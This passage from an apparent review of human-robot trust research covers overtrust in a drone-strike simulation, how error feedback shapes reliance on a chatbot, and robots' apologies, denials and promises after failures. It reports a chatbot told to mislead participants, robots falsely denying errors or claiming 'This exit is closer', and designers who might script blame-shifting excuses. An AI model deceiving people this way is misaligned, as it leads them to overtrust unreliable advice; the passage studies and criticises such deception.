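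After participants answered, a robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. The robot said that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It disagreed with half of their answers, chosen at random.

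| Result | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants' average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. The correction that Jones and colleagues used for their chatbot would predict that about 22% would switch without any persuasion. The actual switching rates were about three times as high.

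A robot that disagrees at random is right only when the person's first answer was wrong. In the laboratory, first answers were right about 72% of the time, so always following the robot when it disagreed would have lowered accuracy in those cases to about 28%. Participants followed it in most disagreements and so lost much of the benefit of their own memory.

Following the robot in the drone task is stronger evidence of overtrust than obeying a harmless request. Whether a visitor should pour orange juice into a plant has no correct answer, so that request can't be used to measure the robot's reliability. In the drone task, each photograph had a correct label, the experimenters knew that the robot's advice was worthless, and participants had already given their own answer. Following the robot also worked against their stated goal of killing enemies without harming civilians. Participants were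 less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests that they considered the danger even though it was imaginary.

Politeness and obedience are also less convincing explanations here. Online, one version of the robot looked like a machine with cameras and gave its opinions only in a text box. People still reversed 65.1% of their answers when it disagreed, compared with 67.9% for the talking humanoid. People who considered the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their answers. Online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85, and those who rated it further above themselves also switched more often. But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have concluded that the robot was capable because they had followed it.

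Participants trusted the robot more than its reliability justified, but their decisions may still have been reasonable given what they knew. They never learned which answers were correct, so their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. The chance of a disagreement, *r*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *r*) in the earlier formula, equals one half only if either the robot or the person is right 50% of the time. A participant who noticed that the robot disagreed with them half the time could therefore work out that one of them was guessing, but not which one, and many already doubted their own memory. The pattern was also hard to notice in 12 trials. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a person who was right 72% of the time on about four trials, instead of six.

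People may defer less when a decision depends on values. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving lives, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. These are self-reports, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants might have explained their choices in similar ways. But people may have good reason to expect a machine to be better at remembering photographs than at making moral decisions.

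### Where the argument holds

The claim that people follow a robot they have seen fail is well supported for emergencies and for odd requests in a laboratory home. It is weaker for repeated decisions in which people learn that the robot was wrong, because many players in Salomons and colleagues' card game then stopped following it. Following a robot is good evidence of trust when people give up their own answer to a question they want to get right, but poor evidence when they have nothing to lose by obeying or see no other way to escape danger.

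The strongest evidence that people trust robots more than the robots' reliability warrants comes from difficult judgements made without feedback, as in the drone simulation. But participants in that simulation did not know that the robot had failed, so their trust is not evidence that people overtrust robots they have seen make mistakes. The visitors in Salem and colleagues' study had seen the robot's mistakes, but their compliance is only weak evidence that they trusted it.

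Jones and colleagues' experiment comes closest to meeting all three conditions, since many people followed a chatbot that they knew had repeatedly misled them. But they rated it poorly afterwards, and the chatbot had no physical body. A comparable test with a robot would need to record people's own answers first, let them see the robot's errors, and make them lose something if they followed bad advice.

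## What feedback on errors does to trust

The participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation saw the robot disagree with them several times, but never saw it make a mistake. When a question has two possible answers and a person and a robot choose different ones, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Ground-truth feedback tells the person the correct answer, so they can count the disagreement for or against the robot.

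Without feedback, people can still use confidence in their own answers to judge a robot, but they learn least about it from the questions on which they most need its help. Suppose someone considers every level of robot reliability equally likely and is justifiably 90% sure of an answer. If the robot disagrees, it is probably wrong, and its expected reliability falls from 50% to 37%, close to the 33% that would follow a confirmed error. If the person is only 60% sure, a disagreement lowers the expected reliability to 47%, and if they are guessing, it stays at 50%.

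Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people use this clue. They asked 46 people which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, then played them the recorded opinion of one of four virtual human advisers. For half of the participants, a tone sounded whenever their final answer was wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung concluded that people can distinguish better advisers from worse ones even without feedback, although in the no-feedback group the effect of accuracy on trust ratings was only a trend (p = 0.07). Using this clue also depends on the adviser making different mistakes from the person. An adviser who makes the same mistakes will agree when the person is confidently wrong, and will therefore seem more reliable.

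Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, showed how agreement can mislead people. They asked 301 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each participant then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The study used three models that were each right on 70% of the first 20 tasks, but they matched the answers that most people gave confidently on 40%, 70% or 100% of those tasks. On ten further tasks, all three models made identical predictions, but people followed the model that had matched 100% of the confident answers more than the one that had matched 40%, both when the predictions were right and when they were wrong.

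In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 tasks (50% or 80%). People then relied more on the model if it had been more accurate, and their earlier agreement with it no longer significantly affected their reliance. A summary of an adviser's record can therefore help people judge how much to rely on it, even if they never learn which of its answers were wrong.

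### Immediate, delayed and missing feedback

Salomons and colleagues' card game gave players immediate feedback by showing them the correct drawing after each round, but advice about diet, money or careers may take months to prove right or wrong. By then, the person may have taken much more advice, and other causes may have affected the result. Someone who doesn't get a job after following a robot's interview tips can't easily tell whether the tips were to blame.

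Sometimes people never get feedback. They may never settle a disagreement about a historical event or a friend's motives. Lu and Yin point out that a decision can also prevent feedback, as when a college rejects an applicant and so can't observe how that student would have done there.

In other situations, people get feedback only if they make an effort to check. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, they chose between an outing and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the robot and call for help if it had failed. As the robot continued to work, people's trust rose and they checked less often. In the fourth week, it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if its owner had gone on the outings instead of checking.

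Checking less often can be reasonable, because each success is evidence that the robot is reliable. But checking less often makes a later failure harder to discover.

### The same advice from a person, a robot or a computer

People do not need feedback to start using a robot's advice. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, asked 75 people to judge the distance between two dots that flashed on a screen. The participants then saw a partner's estimate and chose a final answer anywhere between their own estimate and the partner's. Depending on their group, they believed the partner was another participant, the humanoid robot iCub or a computer, but the same algorithm produced all the partners' estimates. Participants did this 66 times without learning the true distances.

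On average, people moved 35% of the way towards the robot's estimate, compared with 26% for the computer and 23% for the human, so they used advice more when they thought it came from a robot. No group received feedback, so the experiment cannot show how feedback would have changed these figures.

The gap between the robot's influence and that of the other advisers was widest at the beginning, when people could rely only on their expectations. Zonca and colleagues estimated that people initially moved 36% of the way towards the robot's answer, 24% towards the computer's and 21% towards the human's. By the end, the figures were 34%, 28% and 25%.

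People's reactions to the first disagreement also depended on who they thought their partner was. When their first estimate was far from their partner's, people with the robot gave its advice about 15 percentage points more weight throughout the experiment than people with a human or computer partner gave theirs. When the first estimates were close, the differences were not significant. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people blamed themselves for a large disagreement with the robot, but blamed the partner when it was a human or a computer. These comparisons involved only about a dozen people per group and do not test for a primacy effect.

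Participants trusted the robot more than the other partners, but they would have been more accurate if they had followed all three more. Their own estimates were off by about 20% on average, and their partners' by about 10%. If these errors were independent and not consistently too high or too low, the best final answer would have been about 80% of the way from the participant's estimate to the partner's. Yet participants rated their own accuracy at about 6.3 out of 10 and their partner's at about 5.8.

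Feedback can correct this kind of undertrust. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, in which participants predicted whether couples would want a second date. They then saw the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than people on average, and could revise their own. Some participants learned the real outcome after each revised prediction. This feedback increased the weight they gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations, a larger and more consistent effect than that of explaining the AI's predictions. The feedback improved their accuracy only modestly.

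These results seem to conflict with *Algorithm Aversion*, in which people who had seen a model's errors became less willing to bet on it. The difference may arise because those people had to choose between the model's forecasts and a human's, while Ahn and colleagues' participants could move partway towards the AI's prediction. People may be willing to give an imperfect adviser more weight without letting it make the whole decision.

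### Learning whether a chatbot is reliable

Jones and colleagues tested the effects of feedback using a chatbot that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, for up to five minutes each.

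For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions that the participant had answered confidently and correctly and two answered confidently but incorrectly. The chatbot argued for the correct answer in all four conversations, in two or in none, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so people could not judge its reliability by counting agreements. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer.

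In the first experiment, 123 people learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, they adopted the chatbot's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The difference between 95% and 61% was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from 80%.

Participants were easier to persuade on the fifth question because it was one of those they were least sure about. Even so, the 61% was well above the 40% baseline mentioned earlier. In the fourth conversation, about a question they had answered confidently, people with the always-wrong chatbot had adopted its answer in only 35% of disagreements. They had learned to resist it on such questions, but many still gave way when they were unsure.

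Some of these people may have had defensible reasons. Someone who started with a flat belief about the chatbot would expect it to be right only 17% of the time after four errors, and should stick with their own answer even if it was a guess. But someone who started with the confident belief described earlier would still expect it to be right 57% of the time, and could reasonably follow it when they were only guessing.

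The second experiment repeated the first with 128 people, who received no feedback. The chatbot's record made no detectable difference to how often they adopted its answer on the fifth question. They did so 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

When the chatbot disagreed with these participants in the first four conversations, they adopted the always-right chatbot's answers 83% of the time and the always-wrong chatbot's 53% of the time. They resisted some of the false claims but did not rely less on the chatbot afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of their own answer to keep it but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

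### How feedback can raise or lower reliance

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in ways other than whether they received feedback. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, in which they randomly assigned 420 people to receive feedback or not. They also made it much harder for the chatbot to persuade people on the fifth question, by choosing the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer for the wrong one.

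| Type of advice | Always right in the first four | Always wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 48% of people and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded only 21%, which was not significantly more than the 3% expected without persuasion. People could therefore learn to resist an unreliable adviser, at least when they were confident in their own answer.

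Feedback also made the chatbot with a perfect record more persuasive, which led people to abandon correct answers on the fifth question. They may still have been reasoning well, because the feedback had shown them that two of their four confident answers were wrong and all four of the chatbot's were right. Someone who started out considering every accuracy rate for the chatbot equally likely would now expect it to be right 83% of the time, and might reasonably doubt an answer they had felt sure of. A robot that has earned people's trust could similarly mislead them when it makes a rare mistake.

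Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints persuaded 17%, but the chatbot's record did not affect persuasion significantly more in conversations than in hints. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may treat the advice as a cue whose accuracy they can learn, and that conversation may separately make the advice more persuasive. If so, people could learn to distrust a robot that only points to an answer, as long as they find out when it is wrong.

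### Chatbots and human advisers

A fourth experiment compared a chatbot with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone making decisions received feedback, and their adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Across all conversations, people chose the answer their adviser argued for 83% of the time with the chatbot and 65% of the time with a human. The chatbot had an advantage from the first conversation, in which 83% of the people it disagreed with adopted its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers.

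A good record helped the chatbot much more than it helped human advisers. On the fifth question, the chatbot persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference.

One possible reason is that the human advisers often argued badly for correct answers. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended the truth, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. People might also expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, and so treat its record as a better guide to what it will do next. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the chatbot identified it as an AI.

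Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots tends to start high and be lost, instead of building up gradually. In the first experiment, people adopted the always-wrong chatbot's answers in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the fourth experiment, adoption of the always-right chatbot's answers rose from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant change. An exploratory comparison, better matched for how often the chatbot argued for the truth, found an increase from 74% to 90%. Trust may therefore grow with a good record, but it has little room to grow when people already accept most of an adviser's answers.

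Feedback did not help people work out why the chatbot was wrong. After the first experiment, participants rated two explanations for its incorrect statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with the always-wrong chatbot rated honest mistakes 5.7 on average and instructions to mislead them 5.9. The researchers had instructed it to mislead them. An adviser that knows little about physics might still give good advice about medicines, but one instructed to mislead might do so on any subject. Someone who can't tell which kind they have doesn't know whether to distrust its advice on other subjects.

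### What a physical robot might change

People need feedback on errors whether or not the adviser has a body. Players in Salomons and colleagues' card game followed the robots less often after the robots had misled them, much as Jones and colleagues' participants did with the chatbot. The size of the effect could differ considerably outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues' participants were mostly students, took part in only one session, and were not paid for correct answers. They also received the feedback directly from the experimenters, so they had little reason to doubt it.

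People can see some of a physical robot's errors without being told the correct answer, such as when it drives into the wrong room or drops a cup. But these failures may be weak evidence of how good its advice is.

A robot's presence might also make its advice harder to refuse, as it seemed to in Bainbridge and colleagues' experiment with the books. Zonca and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this holds for advice, because participants could not see iCub during the task. They had only met it briefly beforehand, when it greeted them and pointed at its touch screen.

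A household robot might count the tablets left in a box and suggest what to eat. Its owner can check the count immediately but not the suggestion, so the owner could learn to doubt the robot's counts while still following equally poor advice about food.

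## Apologies, promises and other repairs after a robot's error

When people learn that a robot has given them bad advice, they usually trust it less. Researchers have tested what the robot could say or do to win that trust back. Esterwood and Robert (2022) define trust repair as an effort to restore trust after a violation, whether the violation was real or only perceived, and list apologies, denials, explanations and promises as its usual forms. A robot can also correct its mistake in front of the person. After miscounting the tablets left in a box, a household robot might:

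- apologise, which means accepting responsibility and expressing regret
- promise to count correctly next time
- deny that it made a mistake
- explain that two tablets were stuck together
- empty the box and count again while its owner watches

When a robot miscounts, only a recount gives its owner a better answer. A true explanation can help the owner predict when the robot will miscount again, but an apology may not. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) note that apologies between people also provide emotional support and regulate social relations, and an apology can do both without showing how reliable the robot is.

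How well a repair works depends partly on what kind of failure people think they saw. A robot fails in competence when it lacks the ability to do better, and in integrity when it violates a principle that the person expected it to respect, such as keeping a promise. A wrong tablet count could be either, depending on whether the robot misread the box or lied. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati explain in *I Don't Believe You* (2019) that people give more weight to successes when judging competence and to failures when judging integrity. A mathematician who solves a hard problem still seems brilliant after a slip in addition, but one act of cheating can ruin a student's reputation. An apology confirms that the failure happened, so it should do less harm after a failure of competence than after a failure of integrity, where a denial might work better. Kim and colleagues had found this pattern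 among people judging an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return.

### Apologising for a broken promise or denying it

Sebo and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for robots. They had 82 people play a ten-round shooting game against a small humanoid robot. Before the third round, the robot promised not to use a power-up that would immobilise the participant's spaceship for 15 seconds, but it used the power-up anyway. With some participants it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, participants also received a power-up and could immobilise the robot. The table shows how many chose to use it.

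| How the robot reacted at first | Then apologised | Then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Said it hit the wrong button | 14% | 29% |
| Celebrated | 30% | 60% |

Participants gave up points to retaliate. Immobilising the robot earned them about 58 points on average, while the alternative power-up earned them about 90. But the effect of the robot's first reaction had disappeared by the participants' second power-up.

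In a questionnaire after the game, people who had heard the "wrong button" excuse trusted the robot more if it had apologised (3.5 out of 7) than if it had denied the act (2.7). Among those who had seen the robot celebrate, trust did not differ significantly between the apology and the denial. However, these participants agreed more strongly that the robot had lied to them when it truthfully admitted breaking its promise (6.5 out of 7) than when it falsely denied pressing the button (5.1).

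Every robot in the experiment either apologised or denied the act, so the results do not show whether an apology is better than silence. Retaliating against an opponent is also different from rejecting an adviser's answer.

Deliberate violations were also harder to repair in other experiments. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, found that explaining a failure as an error restored people's belief in their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a choice restored only their belief in the partner's ability. This held equally for human and robot partners.

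The evidence on denials is mixed. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation, but *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denials, promises and justifications all worked.

### Speaking after the error or before the next decision

A robot can address its error immediately or wait until the person next has to decide whether to follow it. Robinette and colleagues compared these approaches in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, using a virtual office evacuation like those described earlier. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour. A fire alarm then sounded, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out. The robot guided them towards an unmarked exit, while signs pointed to another exit about the same distance away.

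Some robots that had taken the detour displayed a message in a speech bubble, either on arrival at the meeting room or during the emergency. On arrival, the robot apologised for taking so long or promised to be a better guide "next time". During the emergency, it apologised, promised to be a better guide "this time", or claimed, "This exit is closer." Another group saw an empty speech bubble during the emergency. The table gives the rates at which people followed the robot, inferred from the group sizes, significance tests and total number of followers.

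| Earlier guidance | Message | When it appeared | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| Detour | None | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Detour | Empty bubble | During the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Detour | Apology | After the detour | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Detour | Promise | After the detour | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Detour | Apology | During the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
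| Detour | Promise | During the emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Detour | "This exit is closer" | During the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

When the robot said nothing, 24% of people followed it. All three late messages raised that share significantly, but neither early message did. With apologies and promises combined, 41% of people followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one in 1,000 experiments.

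The evidence is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the two apologies could be due to chance. An empty bubble may also have drawn some attention to the robot, which would make it a fairer comparison for the late messages. The late promise and the claim about the exit clearly did better than the empty bubble, but the late apology's advantage over it fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

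Participants remembered the early messages, so forgetting doesn't explain why those messages failed. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time, whereas "this time" commits the robot to doing better immediately. If so, the wording may matter as much as the timing, but the experiment changed both.

The experiment probably overstates how well the messages would work in practice. The researchers excluded the 29% of participants who could not correctly identify what the robot had told them. In a real emergency, a robot would also have to persuade people who weren't paying attention.

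### How much repairs help on average

Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, describes a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Each study compared at least one repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

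With a large sample, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so a significant effect may not be useful. In an experiment with 3,763 people in two equal groups, a difference in trust of about 0.06 standard deviations would be significant. By comparison, telling people the correct answers in Ahn and colleagues' experiments increased the weight they gave an AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations.

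An average effect can obscure large differences between situations. If a promise does little just after an error but a great deal at the next decision, averaging the two makes promises look mildly useful at both times. The average is also weak evidence about reliance, because people may rate a robot as slightly more trustworthy without changing how often they take its advice. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that apologies don't reliably restore trust, but it doesn't rule out a strong effect from a suitable, well-timed message.

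### Repairs after repeated failures

Trust is harder to repair when a robot keeps making mistakes. Wadley (2023), in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, reports an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert with 240 people, in which a robot made three mistakes. Apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites work by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Because the second failure broke a promise, people may have begun to doubt the robot's integrity as well as its competence.

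An apology can also express emotion. Xu and Howard studied emotional apologies in simulated driving in 2022. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* describes an experiment in which thirty students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot delivered foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task it succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table shows the students' average trust, which started at 65.3 on a scale from 0 to 100.

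| Stage | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

People regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in how friendly and communicative the robot seemed. After the failed delivery, its warmth ratings returned to the high 70s, while its competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Even that smaller rise is hard to justify, because the robot had not yet performed any better.

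Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery may have happened without it. The figures given earlier for willingness to let the robot try again (90% after one failure and 63% after two) also come from people who had already heard the apology, so the experiment cannot show how many would have agreed without one. Those who refused after the second failure commonly pointed out that the robot had made two errors in two simple tasks.

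Apologies may also annoy people who already doubt robots. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes, trust fell further after the first apology. Several said that on a noisy building site, with little time, they would prefer immediate action to an apology. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their preference is consistent with *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment in which compensation worked better than the other repairs.

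*Oops, I Did It Again* tested whether it helps for a robot to show that it is aware of its failures. Each of 54 participants solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed during three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up because it had not fully closed its gripper. The robot then responded in one of three ways:

- It carried on as if nothing had happened.
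- It apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to make any necessary fixes.
- It named the error, apologised and corrected any misplaced or missing piece itself.

When the robot had misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the problem in either way. One participant whose robot stayed silent was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". When the robot had frozen, acknowledging the problem made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because the robot had already resumed its work and nobody needed to do anything.

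The vague admission raised trust about as much as the precise one, although it left the participant to fix the puzzle. With 54 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and some participants thought less of a robot that needed their help. But a robot can apparently regain much of the trust it has lost without correcting its mistake. The higher trust here may have been partly justified, because a robot that detects its errors is a safer partner than one that doesn't.

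### How a successful repair can mislead

People are often right to stop trusting a robot after an error. If an apology restores their trust but the robot is no more reliable, they may go from justified doubt to overtrust. Kox (2025) therefore argues in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* that the goal should be calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. By that standard, an experiment that measures only whether trust rises cannot show whether a repair helped people.

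The virtual office simulation shows that a repair can succeed without being accurate. The claim "This exit is closer" was associated with a rise from 24% to 73% in the share of people who followed the robot, although the two exits were about equally far away. The claim didn't explain why the robot had taken a detour or indicate whether it would take another. Following the robot did no harm in that simulation because it led people to a real exit, but a robot with a faulty map could have displayed the same words.

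A message gives people a reason to change their minds only if a reliable robot is more likely to give it than an unreliable one. Suppose that after an error there is a 50% chance that the robot has fixed the fault. It will be right 90% of the time if it has and 50% if it hasn't, so a person should expect it to be right 70% of the time. If the robot always announces a successful fix, but also announces one in 20% of cases where the fault remains, then:

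P(fixed | announcement) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

The expected reliability rises to 83%, so someone who is right 75% of the time now has good reason to follow the robot. But if designers have programmed the robot to make the announcement after every error, the announcement is uninformative. The expected reliability stays at 70%, and the same person should keep their own answer. If they believe the announcement anyway and the fault remains, following the robot in every disagreement lowers their accuracy from 75% to 50%.

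A scripted apology is not evidence that a robot will perform better next time. In the experiments on detours and construction tasks, the robots apologised because the researchers had programmed them to, whether or not their performance would improve.

Explanations can mislead in the same way when designers choose them for their effect. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen on robot navigation, in which blaming external factors repaired trust best and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A company that wants customers to keep using its robot therefore has a reason to make it blame the lighting, even when the lighting was not the cause. Sebo and colleagues warn that false accounts can mislead people about a robot's abilities and intentions, and that a denial can backfire if people later discover the truth.

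Trust can rise after a robot apologises without the apology having misled anyone. Shill, Hakim and Dey (2024), in *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality*, had a humanoid robot answer ten easy questions, such as how many sides a triangle has, and apologise after each wrong answer. Of the 94 participants, 84% reported that their trust increased when it apologised. This may reflect the correct answers they also heard rather than overtrust. Someone who initially thought every level of reliability equally likely, then heard eight correct answers and two wrong ones, would raise their estimate of the robot's reliability from 50% to 75% without any apology. No group heard the errors without the apologies, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the apologies from that of the correct answers.

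### What a robot would have to know and disclose

The best defence of trust repair is that some errors make people trust a robot too little. Trying to restore trust is then justified if the robot usually performs better, or if someone has fixed the cause of the error.

An error was unrepresentative in the earlier example if the robot was working. The person in that example believed that the robot was either working or broken, and one error lowered the reliability they expected from 94% to 57%. If the robot is working, that person will now reject much good advice. Evidence that it is working would restore deserved trust and could prevent the kind of loss people suffered in *Algorithm Aversion* when they abandoned the better forecaster.

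A fix can also justify more trust, but it makes the robot's earlier record less informative. An update that stops a robot miscounting tablets might introduce another fault, so even the robot's earlier correct counts become weaker evidence. The owner needs to know how the robot has performed since the update. Wadley reports a similar view from Esterwood, who thinks robots should master a task before they try to repair trust.

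To justify a repair, a robot would need to know four things:

- that it made an error
- what caused the error
- whether the same cause could affect the decision the person now faces
- how often it is right when that cause is absent, or since the fix

It would have to disclose all four, along with anything it was unsure of. For example, the household robot might report that it miscounted the tablets because the room was dark, that the light is now on, and that 48 of its last 50 counts in good light were correct. An owner who began by thinking every accuracy rate equally likely could then expect it to be right about 94% of the time in good light. They would also know to distrust its counts in the dark, which they would not have learned from an apology alone.

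The best time to give this information is probably just before the owner's next decision. Messages had the most influence at that point in the virtual office, so a true message could help most then, but a false one could also do the most harm.

A robot that does not know the cause of an error can still admit that something may be wrong, as the puzzle robot did, and ask the person to check. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* recommends that after two failures a robot should switch to a mode in which people verify its work. For a counting task, it suggests the robot show an annotated photograph so that people can check the number themselves.

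These conditions are hard to meet because the fault that caused an error may also affect the robot's account of it. A robot that can't detect that two tablets are stuck together may not be able to report this as the reason it miscounted. The conditions are even harder to meet after a failure of integrity, because people would have to trust the robot's honesty to accept its explanation. An owner who suspects that the robot lied about the tablets needs evidence from another source, such as a pharmacist's own count.

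## Keeping trust in line with reliability during joint decisions

People may not use what a robot tells them, even when it is honest. An owner who hears that 48 of the robot's last 50 counts in good light were correct might still reject the next count, or might go on accepting its counts after dark. To prevent both mistakes, the robot would have to estimate how much the owner trusts it, compare that with its reliability on the decision at hand, and act when the two differ. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that people need to recognise when a system is reliable and when it isn't, so changing their average trust is not enough.

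### Inferring trust from past choices

A robot can't observe trust, but it can infer it from whether people have taken its advice. In *Would you Take Advice from a Robot?*, Xu and Howard (2020) combine two common statistical tools to do this and to predict whether people will take the robot's advice next time.

A hidden Markov model treats a person as being in one of a few trust states, such as high or low. It has one set of probabilities for moving between states from one decision to the next, and another for making each choice in each state. A computer finds the probabilities that best fit a record of many choices. It can then use one person's choices to infer their probable state. For example, someone who has just rejected the robot's advice three times is probably in a low-trust state.

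The other tool, logistic regression, combines evidence such as the person's probable trust state into a score *z* and converts it into a probability:

P(person takes the advice) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%.

Xu and Howard tested the model on data from two experiments in which people had limited time to decide whether to take a robot's advice. It could predict their decisions in both, although one task required more mental effort than the other. But its predictions got worse after the robot made a mistake, which is when it would be most useful to know whether people still trusted the robot. In response, Xu developed strategies for repairing trust, tested them in simulated driving and examined how they affected the model.

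Researchers often collect data online, where people may not behave as they do when they meet the system in person. In Xu and Howard's driving study, decisions followed a similar trend online and in person, and both groups described similar experiences. That is encouraging for models of driving advice, but in evacuations, people followed a physical robot much more readily than simulations had suggested.

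### A model that includes failures and repairs

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, built a hidden Markov model of trust that includes the robot's failures and messages. Participants played hospital workers. In each of 60 rounds, they either let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steered it by remote control, and they also did a counting task. The robot completed 75% of its deliveries. After each failure it gave a short explanation, a long explanation that described a fix, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The researchers fitted the model to 16 people's choices. The table shows the estimated chance that a person's trust would be high in the next round.

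| What happened | If trust had been high | If trust had been low |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| It failed and denied responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| It failed and gave a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| It failed and gave a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| It failed, apologised and promised to improve | 67% | 4% |
| The person made the delivery | 14% | 0% |

When their trust was high, people sent the robot on all simple deliveries and 91% of complex ones. When their trust was low, they sent it on about half of each kind.

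Suppose the model puts the chance that a person has high trust in the robot at 50% before a simple delivery. If the person sends the robot, the estimate rises to 66%, because someone with high trust would always send it and someone with low trust would do so only 51% of the time. The estimate then rises to 73% if the robot succeeds, or falls to 46% if it fails and apologises.

Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each round, and the model's estimates broadly matched these ratings. In a curve fitted to the results, the chance of high trust rises from 4% at a rating of 1 to 95% at a rating of 10. However, the comparison used the same small group whose choices had produced the model. Every failure also came with a message, so the results don't show whether any message was better than none.

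High trust in the robot was not necessarily deserved. Participants gained 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed and gained 30 when they made the delivery themselves. At 75% reliability, sending the robot earned an average of 12.5 points, so someone who cared only about points should have sent it only if it succeeded more than 87% of the time. Some people may have given up points to avoid the work of steering. But for anyone trying to maximise their score, a message that preserved high trust encouraged the choice that earned fewer points on average.

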